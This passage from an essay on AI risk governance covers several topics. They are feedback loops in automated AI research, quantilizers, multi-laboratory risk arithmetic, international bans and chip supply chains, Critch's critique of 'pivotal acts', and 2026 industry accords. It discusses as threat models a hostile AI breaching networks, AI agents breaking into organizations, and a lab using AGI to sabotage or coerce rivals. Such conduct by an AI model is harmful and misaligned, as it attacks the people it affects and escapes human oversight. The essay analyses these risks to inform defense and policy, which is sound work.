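Suppose the direct effect of existing algorithms on discovery is 0.4. If a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 percent, the total effect is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress eventually slows unless the company adds people or computers. If a 1 percent rise in capability instead speeds up discovery by 1.4 percent, the total is 1.1, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee this, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI improves at finding them.

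Cunningham and colleagues then make a tentative estimate from real data, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by roughly 9 percent. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point would multiply productivity by 2.4, and a 15 percent gain would multiply it by 4. The estimate relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which may overstate the gain in useful results, judging by the gap between coding activity and releases.

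They also find signs that the loops are getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Shortages of skilled people, data, or computers for experiments could hold it back. AI might also become very good at improving its scores on AI research tasks without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work. They call this narrow rather than broad capability.

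The feedback loops partly support the case for modest AI, because thousands of ordinary improvements could transform the field without any improbable idea, but they also undermine its safety. People learn to manage the harms of a million small uses by noticing problems and correcting them, which takes time. If each generation of systems helps build the next, the base distribution moves away from anything people have had time to learn to trust, even if each step applies only 3 bits of selection.

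### What one careful developer cannot prevent

The pessimists can accept almost all of this. A quantilizer might help produce better medicines, cheaper software and years of economic growth. Like the sponge in Yudkowsky's example, it might still do nothing to stop a rival laboratory from building a dangerous AI.

Economic benefits add up across developers, but safety from the most dangerous system depends on every developer. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance per year of building an AI that destroys the world, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 65 percent. If nine of them switch to perfectly safe quantilizers, the risk falls to 10 percent a year, but the remaining laboratory still has a 65 percent chance of building such an AI within ten years.

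Christiano's "free energy" is one way that modest AI could protect people even from a developer who refuses to cooperate. Suppose a hostile AI needs to find one security flaw in a network, and has a 1 percent chance of finding each flaw that defenders have left in place:

| Flaws left in the network | Chance that the hostile AI gets in |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 10 | 10% |
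| 1 | 1% |

Fixing one flaw is an ordinary task that needs little selection, and a modest system could do it thousands of times. But the first 900 repairs reduce the danger by only about a third, and the next 90 account for most of the reduction. Defense built from many small contributions can work if the defenders fix nearly all the flaws before the attacker arrives. It also has to hold against an attacker that may be much better at finding flaws than the defenders' limited systems. Drexler claims that AI-based security services could safely constrain later agents, even superintelligent ones.

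### How much political effort a ban would take

The other option is for governments to stop the tenth laboratory. In his 2021 notes, Ngo roughly estimated how hard this would be by comparing it with other government efforts. He guessed that the United States and China could keep any other country from becoming a leader in AI with about as much competent effort as it took to ban chemical and biological weapons. He thought a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy would take about as much as the fight against climate change, and a joint US–Chinese AGI project about as much as the Apollo program.

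Yudkowsky thought the comparison with chemical weapons was wholly wrong. Few people liked those weapons or made money from them, he said, whereas AI is profitable, and a ban would require governments to shut down existing chip factories and computing centers in allied countries. He thought the effort would be closer to that of the First World War. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, agreed that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons. He added that the biological weapons ban had failed completely, since the Soviet Union built an enormous secret program after signing it.

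Shulman also saw hope in how chips are made, if dangerous AI needs very large amounts of computing power. The most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on the Dutch company ASML for its lithography machines. One such machine has over 100,000 parts. He estimated that the rest of the world could not rebuild that capacity in two years but could in ten. Yudkowsky moved somewhat toward his view, but still worried that countries would copy slightly older technology. Ngo came to think that his own proposals needed too much competent effort to justify his initial optimism, and he raised his estimate of the risk from AI.

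Christiano likewise concedes that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, one that governments have often failed to solve even when the stakes were clear. The response to COVID made him less confident that they would succeed. But he argues that the alternative, a laboratory powerful enough to impose a worldwide limit on computers, could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly treat it as a threat to their existence. He thinks the chance of ordinary political success, though historically unusual, is still much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances.

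### Pivoting without a single actor

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects even to intending to carry out a pivotal act. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he imagines a laboratory that plans to use its AGI to shut down all its competitors by sabotage, threats or mass media campaigns. The laboratory would have to hire people willing to do this. Other institutions would not trust it, its own staff would come to distrust one another, and rivals who learned of the plan would race harder out of fear. The plan could raise the risk of disaster years before anyone had a system able to carry it out.

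He also argues that even if a laboratory's rivals are likely to build something deadly, it doesn't follow that the laboratory has to stop them itself. Its systems will probably show surprising abilities before they reach AGI, and the laboratory can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them and who can then help to regulate AI. In quantilizer terms, a demonstration changes the base distribution. A briefing that would persuade one minister in 10,000 on argument alone might persuade one in ten if the minister had watched an AI break into a bank, without any further selection of its wording.

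One reader replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reader wrote that people who favor pivotal acts are mostly pessimistic about persuading global institutions, and do not assume that a laboratory must act alone.

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggests that many states and companies could each make part of a large change. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers running a rogue AI. One country might design the devices while others install them. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He argued that the proposal sounds less frightening than melting all GPUs only because it is vaguer.

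Splitting an act among many actors can make it easier or harder, depending on how many of them must succeed. If a hundred governments each had an independent 90 percent chance of doing their part, a plan that needed all of them would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, while a plan that needed any sixty would almost never fail. Securing the internet is closer to the second case, because partial protection has some value, while a ban on dangerous AI is closer to the first, at least among the countries that can build it.

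### The attempts of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested Critch's mechanism, since AI agents broke into real organizations and their developers published reports about it. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress and proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among developers, and global cooperation. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

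On September 29, US President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. None of these measures would by itself limit how capable a company's systems become, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

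Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, whose next exchange is due by November. China calls the dialogue the China–U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement, *The Express Tribune* reported. A channel like this could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it is far from the joint control over other countries' AI that Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing.

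These steps are evidence against the view that political action on AI is practically impossible, because both governments and most of the leading American developers acted within a single month after visible failures. They also give the pessimists some support, since every commitment depends on the goodwill of those who made it. In the example of the ten laboratories, if six kept their promises so well that their risk fell to zero but four never signed, the chance of disaster would still be 34 percent a year.
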